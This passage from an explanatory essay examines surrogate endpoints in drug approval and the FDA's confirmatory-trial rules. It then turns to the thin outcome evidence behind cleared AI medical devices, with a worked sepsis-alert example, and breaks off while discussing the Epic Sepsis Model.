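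That changed when doctors combined three drugs. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding the protease inhibitor indinavir to two older drugs suppressed the virus much better and cut the rate of AIDS or death from 11 to 6 percent. The FDA now accepts sustained viral suppression as an endpoint for traditional approval. In 2012, however, Fleming and Powers classed large, durable effects on viral load only as reasonably likely to predict benefit, and only in some settings.

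Each of these surrogates lies close to the cause of the harm, since high pressure damages arteries, LDL builds up in their walls, and HIV destroys the immune system. Researchers had also measured both the marker and the clinical outcome in trials of several kinds of drug, and the effects on the marker were large enough to reveal a relationship between the two. Haemoglobin in sickle cell disease did not lie close to the cause of the harm, and it lacked this trial evidence.

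The short causal path matters less than it may seem, because only trials can confirm it. Extra heartbeats also seemed close to the cause of sudden death. The evidence is expensive, and researchers have validated few surrogates on anything like the scale of blood pressure. They could validate blood pressure only because companies and governments kept running outcome trials after it was already in use as a surrogate.

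### Whether the famous failures are typical

A list of notorious cases can't show how often surrogates fail, because drugs that worked as expected attract fewer papers. Studies that include every trial of a given kind give fairer evidence.

One of these is a review of 16 large trials of early HIV drugs, which Fleming and DeMets summarise. It compares each treatment's effect on CD4 counts with its effect on progression to AIDS or death:

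| | Treatment reduced AIDS or death | Treatment did not |
|---|---|---|
| CD4 count significantly better | 7 trials | 6 trials |
| CD4 count not significantly better | 1 trial | 2 trials |

Half of the treatments worked. Of the 13 that improved CD4 counts, 7 (54 percent) worked, so a good CD4 result barely helped doctors predict whether a treatment would work.

Kemp and Prasad cite a follow-up of 36 cancer drug approvals the FDA granted on surrogates from 2008 to 2012. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 of the drugs had lengthened survival in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was unknown. Only one of the 18 improved quality of life. Some of these drugs may still have lengthened survival, because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug later, which hides a survival gain. But most of the approvals still lacked evidence of the benefit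 that patients care about.

*Surrogate endpoints in trials* also cites a comparison across many diseases. Trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported effects about 46 percent larger, on the odds ratio scale, than trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, though the lower confidence limit was only 5 percent. The paper concludes that surrogate trials overestimate benefits. This goes too far, because a drug should have a larger effect on something it acts on directly than on a stroke years later, and the two groups of trials tested different treatments. The comparison is still a good warning against assuming that a large effect on a marker means a large benefit.

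Drugs that improve a surrogate marker but do little for patients seem to be much more common than those that cause excess deaths, although the deadly ones are more famous.

Selection also works in the opposite direction and hides some failures, because a misleading surrogate can be identified only if someone runs a trial of the clinical outcome and publishes the results. The deaths in the lorcainide trial stayed unpublished for 13 years, and the 13 cancer drugs with unknown effects on survival can't appear on any list of failures.

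### The causes of failure

1. **Off the causal path.** The marker goes along with the disease but does not cause the harm, so changing it does not help (HDL cholesterol, CD4 counts raised by interleukin-2).
2. **Unregistered effects.** The treatment harms or helps patients in a way that the marker does not measure (encainide and flecainide, fluoride, torcetrapib's effects on blood pressure and hormones).
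3. **Several paths.** The disease harms patients in several ways and the marker follows only one (whooping cough antibodies, haemoglobin in sickle cell disease).
4. **Beyond the range.** The treatment pushes the marker past the levels at which trials had shown a benefit (haemoglobin in kidney disease and possibly glucose in ACCORD).

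## Confirmatory trials and withdrawal after approval on a surrogate

A company already selling a drug has little reason to run a trial that might show the surrogate failed to predict a benefit to patients. Accelerated approval therefore requires the company to run one.

### What the company must do

The FDA created accelerated approval by regulation in 1992, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. The company must complete its confirmatory trial "with due diligence", which the FDA takes to mean spending enough on the trial to get an answer as soon as possible. Until then, the drug's label must state that the benefit is uncertain, and the company must send its advertising to the FDA before using it.

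If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA lifts the requirement and converts the approval to traditional approval. If the trial fails, the law allows the FDA to withdraw the approval but doesn't require it to. Each approval covers one indication (a particular use in particular patients), so a drug can lose one indication and keep others. On 30 September 2026, for example, the FDA withdrew lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Patients had been taking the drug for that use since June 2020. It remains on sale as a maintenance treatment for the same cancer.

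The FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) recommends that the confirmatory trial generally measure a clinical endpoint in the same kind of patients. Companies often test cancer drugs in an earlier stage of the same cancer instead, because patients who can get a drug from their own doctor may not want to join a trial that could assign them to the control arm. The FDA sometimes accepts the same surrogate measured for longer. For HIV drugs, 24 weeks of viral suppression used to support accelerated approval, and 48 weeks counted as confirmation.

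### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab (Avastin), made by Genentech, blocks a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. The FDA first approved it in 2004, for colorectal cancer. In a later trial of 722 women with metastatic breast cancer, adding it to paclitaxel produced the 5.9-month gain in progression-free survival mentioned earlier, but no significant gain in overall survival. An advisory committee voted 5 to 4 against approving it for this use, but the FDA granted accelerated approval on 22 February 2008.

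Two confirmatory trials, which combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs, were already under way, and both had reported by mid-2009. The gain in progression-free survival was smaller than in the first trial, at one to three months, and again the drug did not lengthen survival. These results showed that the first trial had probably overstated the drug's effect on the surrogate, but they revealed little about whether progression-free survival predicts survival in breast cancer.

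In July 2010 the advisory committee voted 12 to 1 to remove the indication, and the FDA proposed doing so in December. Genentech asked for a hearing. It argued that bevacizumab might work better with paclitaxel than with the other drugs, and offered to run another trial while the approval stood. Patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive spoke in favour of it. R&D World reported that the committee voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal after the two-day hearing in June 2011.

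FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the indication on 18 November 2011. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the risks she weighed against the benefit included heart attacks, haemorrhage, and perforations of the stomach and intestines. By then, women had been taking the drug under accelerated approval for 3.7 years, and both confirmatory results had been public for more than two years.

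### Makena

Hydroxyprogesterone caproate, sold as Makena, is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women, 37 percent of those on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, versus 55 percent on placebo. The FDA treated early delivery as an intermediate clinical endpoint and approved the drug on 3 February 2011 on condition that a second trial show that the babies were healthier.

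That trial had begun in 2009, before the approval, and took about nine years. Few women in the United States, where doctors were already prescribing the drug, were willing to risk being given a placebo, and most of the 1,708 participants came from other countries, chiefly Russia and Ukraine. The company announced the results in March 2019. About 11 percent of women in each group delivered before 35 weeks, and about 5 percent of babies in each group died or had serious complications.

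The company objected that the new trial had enrolled women at lower risk. Only 22 percent of its placebo group delivered before 37 weeks, against 55 percent in the first trial. The objection was reasonable, since a drug may help only the patients most likely to need it. But the FDA looked for a benefit among the higher-risk women and among the Americans in the new trial and found none. The placebo group in the first trial may also have had an unusually high rate of early delivery by chance, which would have made the drug look more effective than it was.

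The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020 and held a hearing two years later. The final decision came in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). The decision also covered eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). Makena had been on the market for just over 12 years, the last four of them after its confirmatory trial had failed.

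### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, two months after the Makena hearing, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). It changed the system in several ways:

- The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
- By the date of approval, the FDA must set conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date.
- The company must report on progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish what it reports.
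- The FDA has a quicker procedure for withdrawal. The company gets notice, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the matter.

The FDA can use the quicker withdrawal procedure if the confirmatory trial fails, the company is slow to run it, other evidence counts against the drug, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly.

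The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) defines a trial as underway if it has a realistic completion date, has started enrolling patients, and is likely to finish on time given the company's progress and plans. Otherwise the agency does not intend to grant accelerated approval until the company fixes the problem. If enrolment is likely to be especially hard once the drug is on sale, the FDA may want enrolment to be complete before then. Drugs for some very rare diseases can be exempt, as can drugs whose trial depends on a future event such as an outbreak.

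In spring 2026 the FDA still listed both guidances as drafts, and even final guidance wouldn't bind the agency. But in its January 2026 draft on myeloma, the FDA follows the same approach and prefers a single trial that serves both purposes.

The FDA first used the new withdrawal procedure on melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto), a myeloma drug that had delayed progression in its confirmatory trial but may have shortened survival. The final decision came in February 2024, about seven months after the proposal, compared with 11 months for bevacizumab and 30 for Makena. The case was an easy test of the procedure, however, because the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

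### How often the trials confirm a benefit

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used public FDA data to follow all 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. They defined clinical benefit as longer survival or better quality of life. For the 46 indications approved by 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up, they found:

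| Outcome | Indications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to traditional approval | 29 | 63 percent |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22 percent |
| Still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15 percent |
| Clinical benefit shown in a confirmatory trial | 20 | 43 percent |

Since the FDA converted 29 indications and only 20 had a demonstrated benefit, it must have converted at least nine without that evidence. Across the whole period it converted 48 indications: 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, seven on tumour shrinkage, and one after a negative confirmatory trial.

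The definition of benefit is strict, since control patients who switch to the drug can hide a survival gain. But OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports the researchers' warning that relying on published results may have made the share with a benefit look too high.

In 30 of the 48 conversions, the final indication differed from the original, often because the company had tested the drug in patients at an earlier stage of treatment. Cliff told the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), that this can leave important questions unanswered, especially if the trial fails. Patients with the original indication may then never learn whether the drug helps people like them.

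Drugs for other diseases have a similar record. In *Regulatory and Clinical Outcomes of Nononcology Accelerated Approvals*, Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) studied 50 products, including 12 vaccines, that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024. Craven reports that the FDA had converted 19 of them to traditional approval, withdrawn 3 and left 28 under accelerated approval. Ten of the 19 conversions relied on surrogates, and seven used the same endpoint as the original approval.

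Liu argues that nearly all confirmatory trials should measure clinical benefit, because after conversion the FDA can no longer demand such a trial and the company risks a negative result if it runs one. FDA officials, speaking to The Cancer Letter, defended repeating the surrogate in some confirmatory trials. In a rare cancer, a randomised trial may be impossible, and tumours seldom shrink on their own, so a high and lasting response rate must be due to the drug. That is convincing evidence that the drug acts on the tumour, but it doesn't show that patients live longer or feel better. Repeating a surrogate is most defensible when the second trial adds information, as the longer HIV trials did, or when it shows that the first result was inflated, as happened with bevacizumab.

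### The case for earlier access

FDA staff made the case for the programme in *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (Beaver, Howie and colleagues, 2018). Of 93 cancer indications approved this way by May 2017, trials had confirmed a benefit for 51, in a median of 3.4 years. Another 37 were still unconfirmed, and the FDA or the company had withdrawn only five. Patients could therefore get the successful drugs years before their benefit was confirmed. By 2022 the share withdrawn had risen to about 12 percent. Julia Beaver of the FDA called this "an appropriate trade-off" and added that the agency might be too cautious.

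The 5 percent figure is low partly because many of the approvals were recent, and a drug approved in 2016 had little time to fail by 2017.

The 3.4 years is also an upper estimate of the time gained, because the confirmatory trials might have finished sooner without early approval. A company that couldn't sell its drug in the meantime would have had a stronger reason to hurry, and patients would have had a stronger reason to enrol. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* (Schuster Bruce, Brhlikova and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that surrogates save only 11 months of development time on average in US cancer trials, although that estimate covers more than accelerated approvals. It also cites the European Medicines Agency's figure of four years for its own conditional route.

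A better way to judge the trade-off is to estimate what patients gained. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, combined trial results with records from Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They estimated that 178,708 patients received drugs for 90 cancer indications during the period of early access and gained 76,164 years of life in total, about five months each on average. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

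The gain was very uneven. Only 45 percent of patients received a drug for an indication with a proven survival benefit, and 17 percent received one for an indication that later lost its approval. Three approvals (nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer) produced 68 percent of the years gained. These results support early access for drugs with large effects. A stricter standard that still admitted those three would have kept most of the benefit, though regulators could not have been sure in advance which three to admit.

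### Which safeguards work

The best evidence is for starting the confirmatory trial early. FDA staff compared cancer indications according to whether the trial was under way at the time of accelerated approval:

| | Trial under way | Trial not started |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to conversion | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Median time to withdrawal | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

Companies with more money or more promising drugs may start their trials earlier, so the head start may not explain the whole difference. A head start also doesn't guarantee a quick answer, as Makena's nine-year trial shows. The important factor is how many patients have enrolled before the drug goes on sale. A safety study that the FDA ordered in 2021 for Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients by autumn 2025 (Hilzenrath 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market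 for Years*).

Deadlines have been much less effective. HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline* reports that companies have generally finished confirmatory trials late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, with data to August 2025, found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation were past their deadline.

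A late confirmatory trial is also a mild warning about the drug itself. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a survival gain reached full approval in a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 for the others. FDORA lets the FDA withdraw a drug because its trial is late, but deadlines will only work if companies expect the agency to use that power.

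The FDA's power to withdraw approval has worked mainly because most companies voluntarily give up an indication when the agency asks. When Genentech and Makena's owner refused, their drugs stayed on sale during the disputes. The new procedure should shorten such disputes, but the FDA still has no deadline for opening one.

These safeguards do not apply to a drug that receives traditional approval on a surrogate. Most recent cancer approvals based on surrogates have been traditional, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. The share of trials with overall survival as a main endpoint fell from 40 percent in 2006–2010 to 18.7 percent in 2021–2025.

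## How medical algorithms are cleared and what is measured

Even a poorly validated drug surrogate is a change measured in patients who took the drug. Most medical algorithms reach American hospitals without any such measurement, because their makers usually need to show only that the product is very similar to one already on the market.

### The three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A tongue depressor is in class I, most software that analyses medical images is in class II, and a pacemaker is in class III. The class largely determines which of three routes to market a device takes.

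| Route | What the maker must show | AI devices authorised, 1995 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | 1,376 (96.2 percent) |
| De Novo | A new kind of device, with low to moderate risk, is reasonably safe and effective | 37 (2.6 percent) |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, usually on evidence from clinical studies | 17 (1.2 percent) |

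*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts 1,430 devices on the FDA's public list, 331 of them authorised in 2025. Updated versions with their own submissions are counted separately, so the number of distinct products is smaller.

Premarket approval is the closest of the three routes to drug approval. A device with no equivalent on the market falls into class III automatically, even if its risk is low. Its maker can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to put it in a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category of device with its own rules, called special controls, and later makers can claim equivalence to the first device. Viz.ai's stroke software, which the 2019 proposal in *Science* cited as a good example, took this route.

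The equivalence route is also much quicker. For devices authorised in 2024, the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*).

### A 510(k) step by step

Suppose a company has written software that marks suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company first states which patients and condition the software is for and its intended use, such as helping radiologists decide which X-rays to read first. The evidence it needs depends on the intended use, so software that reorders a radiologist's queue needs different evidence from software that makes the diagnosis.

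The company then picks a predicate, the earlier device with which it will compare its own. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ, but not in ways that raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. If the choice is unclear, the company can ask the FDA for advice before submitting. The special controls for the predicate's category largely determine which tests the company must run.

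The company next runs a standalone test, in which it tries the finished software on X-rays that it did not use in development and compares the results with a reference standard, such as the agreed opinion of several radiologists. It may set a goal in advance, for example that the lower confidence limit for sensitivity must exceed 80 percent. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, three FDA statisticians, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), call diagnostic accuracy the key assessment of such a model. They recommend test data from several health systems that did not supply the training data. A company that randomly splits one hospital's images into training and test sets will probably overestimate how well its software works elsewhere.

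Chen and colleagues also warn about software that discards poor images before analysing the rest. Suppose a test set contains 100 X-rays showing a collapsed lung, and the software rejects 20 as unreadable and flags 72 of the other 80. The company could report a sensitivity of 90 percent. But if the rejected images were actually difficult cases that the software would have missed, its sensitivity across all 100 is 72 percent.

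If the software is meant to assist a doctor, the FDA generally also wants a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same images with and without it. These studies often use stored images, leave out the patient's history, and include a far higher proportion of patients with the disease than a hospital would see. This gives the study more statistical power, but it makes the software's alerts look more reliable than they will be in practice. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, nine in ten alerts are correct when half the patients have the condition, but only about one in twelve when 1 percent do.

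Some makers have gone further and run prospective studies with a comparison group, for example on software that points out polyps during a colonoscopy. But a 510(k) doesn't normally require the company to find out what happened to any patient.

### How an evidence gap passes from device to device

The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 main predicates for the devices cleared in 2024. The FDA had cleared 137 of them through a 510(k) and four through De Novo. Half of the 141 had been on the market for about two years or less.

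Small losses can accumulate along such a chain. If the FDA accepted each new device as equivalent when its sensitivity was at most 3 points below its predicate's, sensitivity could fall from 92 percent in the first device to 80 percent in the fifth, even though every comparison had looked acceptable. (The FDA has no such general margin.) A maker that tests its own software on new data will at least notice the decline, and the reviewer can notice it too.

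If nobody tested whether the first device helped patients, showing that later devices are equivalent to it doesn't establish whether they help. For example, neither of the WAVE platform's two clearances relied on comparison with a device that had been shown to prevent patients from deteriorating.

A device's task can also differ from its predicate's. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 descended directly from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed between a device and its predicate. A review of intensive-care products, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, found that most differed only slightly from their predicates, for example in using a different model or excluding children.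 But three, including an algorithm that checks the position of breathing tubes, had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image.

FDA rules allow a company to use a predicate device even if its maker has voluntarily recalled it (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*).

*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) describes the "daisy-chaining" of predicates as a problem for medical devices in general, because it makes it hard to work out why the FDA considered a particular device equivalent. Software that learns from data adds a further difficulty, since two programs with the same purpose and design may make different mistakes if they were trained on data from different patients. A similar description is therefore weaker evidence of equivalence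 for two algorithms than for two catheters.

### Clinical software that the FDA does not review

Some software that influences treatment never enters this process. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

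1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

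The first criterion keeps most medical AI under review, since most of it reads images. The FDA counts repeated readings from a heart tracing or a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but generally not a blood pressure reading from a routine visit. The exclusion also covers only software for professionals, not for patients.

The FDA published its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The previous version, from 2022, had treated software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options as a device. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute, according to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington. The FDA still holds that a single recommendation fails the third criterion. But if only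 one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules.

FDA staff have illustrated the boundary with pairs of similar products, in Faruq and Deoras (2026), *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA reviews it as a device | Why |
|---|---|---|
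| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours | Too urgent for the doctor to check the reasoning |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Too urgent |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings | Uses an image |
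| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Uses a signal |

An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device even if it uses only ordinary patient records. So is software that predicts whether a heart failure patient will need to be hospitalized.

The boundary depends more on the type of data and the urgency of the decision than on the size of the consequences. Software that estimates survival after a lung transplant could affect whether a patient gets one, yet its maker doesn't have to show the FDA that the estimate is accurate. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation results to users as part of meeting the fourth criterion, but it doesn't check that description before the software goes on sale.

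JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The practical effect may be small, because the decision-support guidance still refers readers to the version published by an international group of regulators.

### What the audits found

Companies' full submissions to the FDA are not public, so researchers who want to know what evidence supports cleared devices mostly rely on the summaries that the agency publishes. Three large audits have used them:

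| Devices authorised up to | Number of devices | Where the researchers looked | Randomised studies | Devices with patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 691 | FDA summaries, adverse event reports and recalls | 6 | 3 |
| August 2024 | 903 | FDA website and summaries | 12 | Not counted |
| December 2025 | 1,357 | FDA records, a radiology catalogue, ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed | Not counted | 3 |

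In the audit of 691 devices, 323 summaries (47 percent) did not report a study design. Only 53 devices had data from prospective studies. The count of three devices with patient outcomes is generous, because the researchers counted vital signs as outcomes along with survival.

Windecker and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 903 devices. Of these, 505 (56 percent) reported a study of clinical performance, 218 stated that none had been done, and 180 gave no information. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. The summaries did not give the design of the other 259.

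The newest and largest audit, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), followed devices from clearance to trial results. It searched PubMed for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". It also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and looked for publications from those trials. It linked 34 devices (2.5 percent) to registered trials, of which 12 had posted results and 12 had led to peer-reviewed papers.

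Abulibdeh and colleagues then classified each of the 34 trials by its main endpoint. Only three used a patient-centred outcome, meaning death, serious illness, daily functioning or quality of life. Another three measured processes such as workflow. The remaining 28 (82 percent) measured diagnostic accuracy or another endpoint that the researchers call a surrogate. They use the word more loosely than the FDA does, because accuracy describes the software, not the patient.

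Most of the trials were also small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling 500 people or fewer. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials, while cardiology had 126 devices and 12 trials.

There are probably more than three such trials. A trial that a university ran after clearance would not appear on the FDA's summary page, and some of those pages were unavailable. The count would also exclude a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome, and companies may have unpublished studies. The paper's title should therefore specify that the researchers found only three such trials in public records.

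The denominator of 1,357 is also too large. Lee and Youn examined 1,094 radiology devices and describe 465 of them as general software for processing or managing images. Nobody would expect a mortality trial of a program that organises scans. A fairer denominator would include only software that detects, predicts or recommends something, but no audit has calculated one. Even if only a third of the devices belonged in the count, three would still be less than 1 percent of them.

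Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare AI with other devices, so their audit can't show that AI is held to a lower standard than an ordinary scanner or blood test. They did not record how independently each device operates either, which matters because a program that makes a diagnosis on its own needs stronger evidence than one that measures a tumour for a radiologist to check.

### Recalls as a sign of weak evidence

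If thin evidence lets bad devices through, devices without clinical studies should be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3 percent). Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

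But Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether the product included hardware, which seems to matter a great deal. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only products. A scanner can have faults unrelated to its algorithm, such as a faulty lock or a loud magnet.

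In the same 903 devices, the recall rate was 7.8 percent without a clinical study and 2.6 percent with one. After adjusting for hardware and other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology product combining software and hardware would have a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7 percent with one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely (1.6 to 16.8 percent and 1.2 to 12.7 percent). Clinical studies may prevent some recalls, but the evidence is much weaker than the earlier paper suggests.

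Recalls are a poor measure of benefit because companies recall products that malfunction and have no reason to recall an algorithm that works as described but makes no difference to patients.

### The case for judging algorithms on accuracy

There is a good argument for the FDA's focus on accuracy. A diagnostic test gives a doctor information, and whether the patient benefits depends on what the doctor does with it and whether the treatment works. The company that makes the test controls neither. Few people would demand a mortality trial before a hospital buys a more accurate thermometer, and regulators already judge many other diagnostics by their accuracy.

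Trials of patient outcomes can also be too large to be practical. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people scanned have a dangerous condition. Radiologists find 17 of the 20 on their own and 19 with the software. If treatment saves one in ten patients, the software prevents 0.2 deaths per 1,000 scans. If 10 of every 1,000 people scanned would die without the software, a trial would need about 3.8 million people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The company would probably replace the software several times before such a trial ended. By contrast, a trial would need only about 140 patients with the condition in each arm to show that sensitivity rose from 85 to 95 percent.

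The argument that better accuracy will help patients is strongest when the software finds something that doctors already look for and have a proven treatment for. Trials have then shown that the treatment works, so better detection should help, provided that the extra cases respond to treatment like the others. Accuracy in that setting resembles a validated surrogate with a narrow context of use. The argument is much weaker for a score that predicts a patient's general deterioration, because there may be no particular treatment to give and so no treatment trials to rely on. In either case, a 510(k) compares the device with its predicate and doesn't require anyone to establish which situation applies.

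It also assumes that doctors weigh the software's output like any other piece of information. The FDA doubts this in urgent situations. Faruq and Deoras explain that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when they are short of time, and that this is one reason the agency keeps time-critical software under review. To judge a stroke or sepsis alarm, the FDA would therefore need to know how well doctors perform when they use it, as well as how accurate the software is. A reader study partly answers that question, but it tests doctors on stored images in a quiet room, not in a busy emergency department.

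The comparison with other diagnostics is partly fair, because none of the audits includes ordinary devices and so they can't justify singling out AI. But treating the two alike doesn't show that accuracy predicts benefit for either kind of product.

The public record often lacks even accuracy figures. Windecker and colleagues found a sensitivity figure for only 183 of the 903 devices (20 percent) and an AUC for 82. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity for 49 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (29 percent). Some of the others, such as programs that sharpen images, have no sensitivity to report, and the FDA may have seen figures that it did not publish. But a hospital choosing between two algorithms for the same disease often can't compare their accuracy.

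## From an accurate prediction to a healthier patient

Patients benefit from an algorithm only if it flags someone in danger, a clinician sees the flag and gives care the patient would not otherwise have received, and that care works. AUC and sensitivity measure only the first step.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has an algorithm that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and the sooner they start, the better.

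Of 10,000 inpatients, 500 develop sepsis. The algorithm has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, so it flags 400 of the 500, along with 950 of the 9,500 patients without sepsis. Doctors are already treating half of the 400, so the flag is new information for only the other 200. Clinicians act on 40 percent of those 200 flags, so 80 patients get treatment sooner. Earlier treatment cuts their risk of death from 20 to 16 percent.

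Deaths averted = cases × sensitivity × share not yet treated × share acted on × fall in risk

= 500 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 3.2

The algorithm averts about three deaths. Changing one number at a time shows where the benefit is lost:

| Change | Deaths averted |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| Sensitivity rises from 80 to 90 percent | 3.6 |
| The algorithm finds every case | 4.0 |
| Clinicians act on 80 percent of the flags instead of 40 | 6.4 |
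| Doctors are already treating 80 percent of the flagged patients instead of half | 1.3 |

Because these numbers are multiplied together, improving any of them by the same proportion saves the same number of lives. Sensitivity is already 80 percent, so even a perfect algorithm would avert less than one further death. The response to the flags has much more room to improve.

In a real hospital, these steps affect one another. A better algorithm might find mainly the cases that doctors miss. If doctors would otherwise have treated none of the 50 extra patients, higher sensitivity would prevent 0.8 deaths instead of 0.4. Accuracy also affects how staff respond. Only 400 of the 1,350 flags (30 percent) are correct, and nurses may stop responding after repeated false alarms.

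A stronger response can also harm patients. If clinicians treated the same 40 percent of the falsely flagged patients, they would give antibiotics and fluids to 380 people without sepsis to treat 80 with it. The whole benefit would disappear if that treatment killed one in 120 of the patients without sepsis. The real risk is probably much lower, and doctors would examine most of these patients before treating them. But sensitivity does not measure this harm at all, and specificity measures only how often patients without sepsis are flagged, not what happens to them afterward. Encainide and flecainide failed in the same way, by harming patients through an effect that the marker did not measure.

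### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to a large share of American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

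In a study of 38,455 hospital stays, patients developed sepsis in 2,552. At the study's alert threshold, Epic's sepsis model flagged 6,971 stays (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

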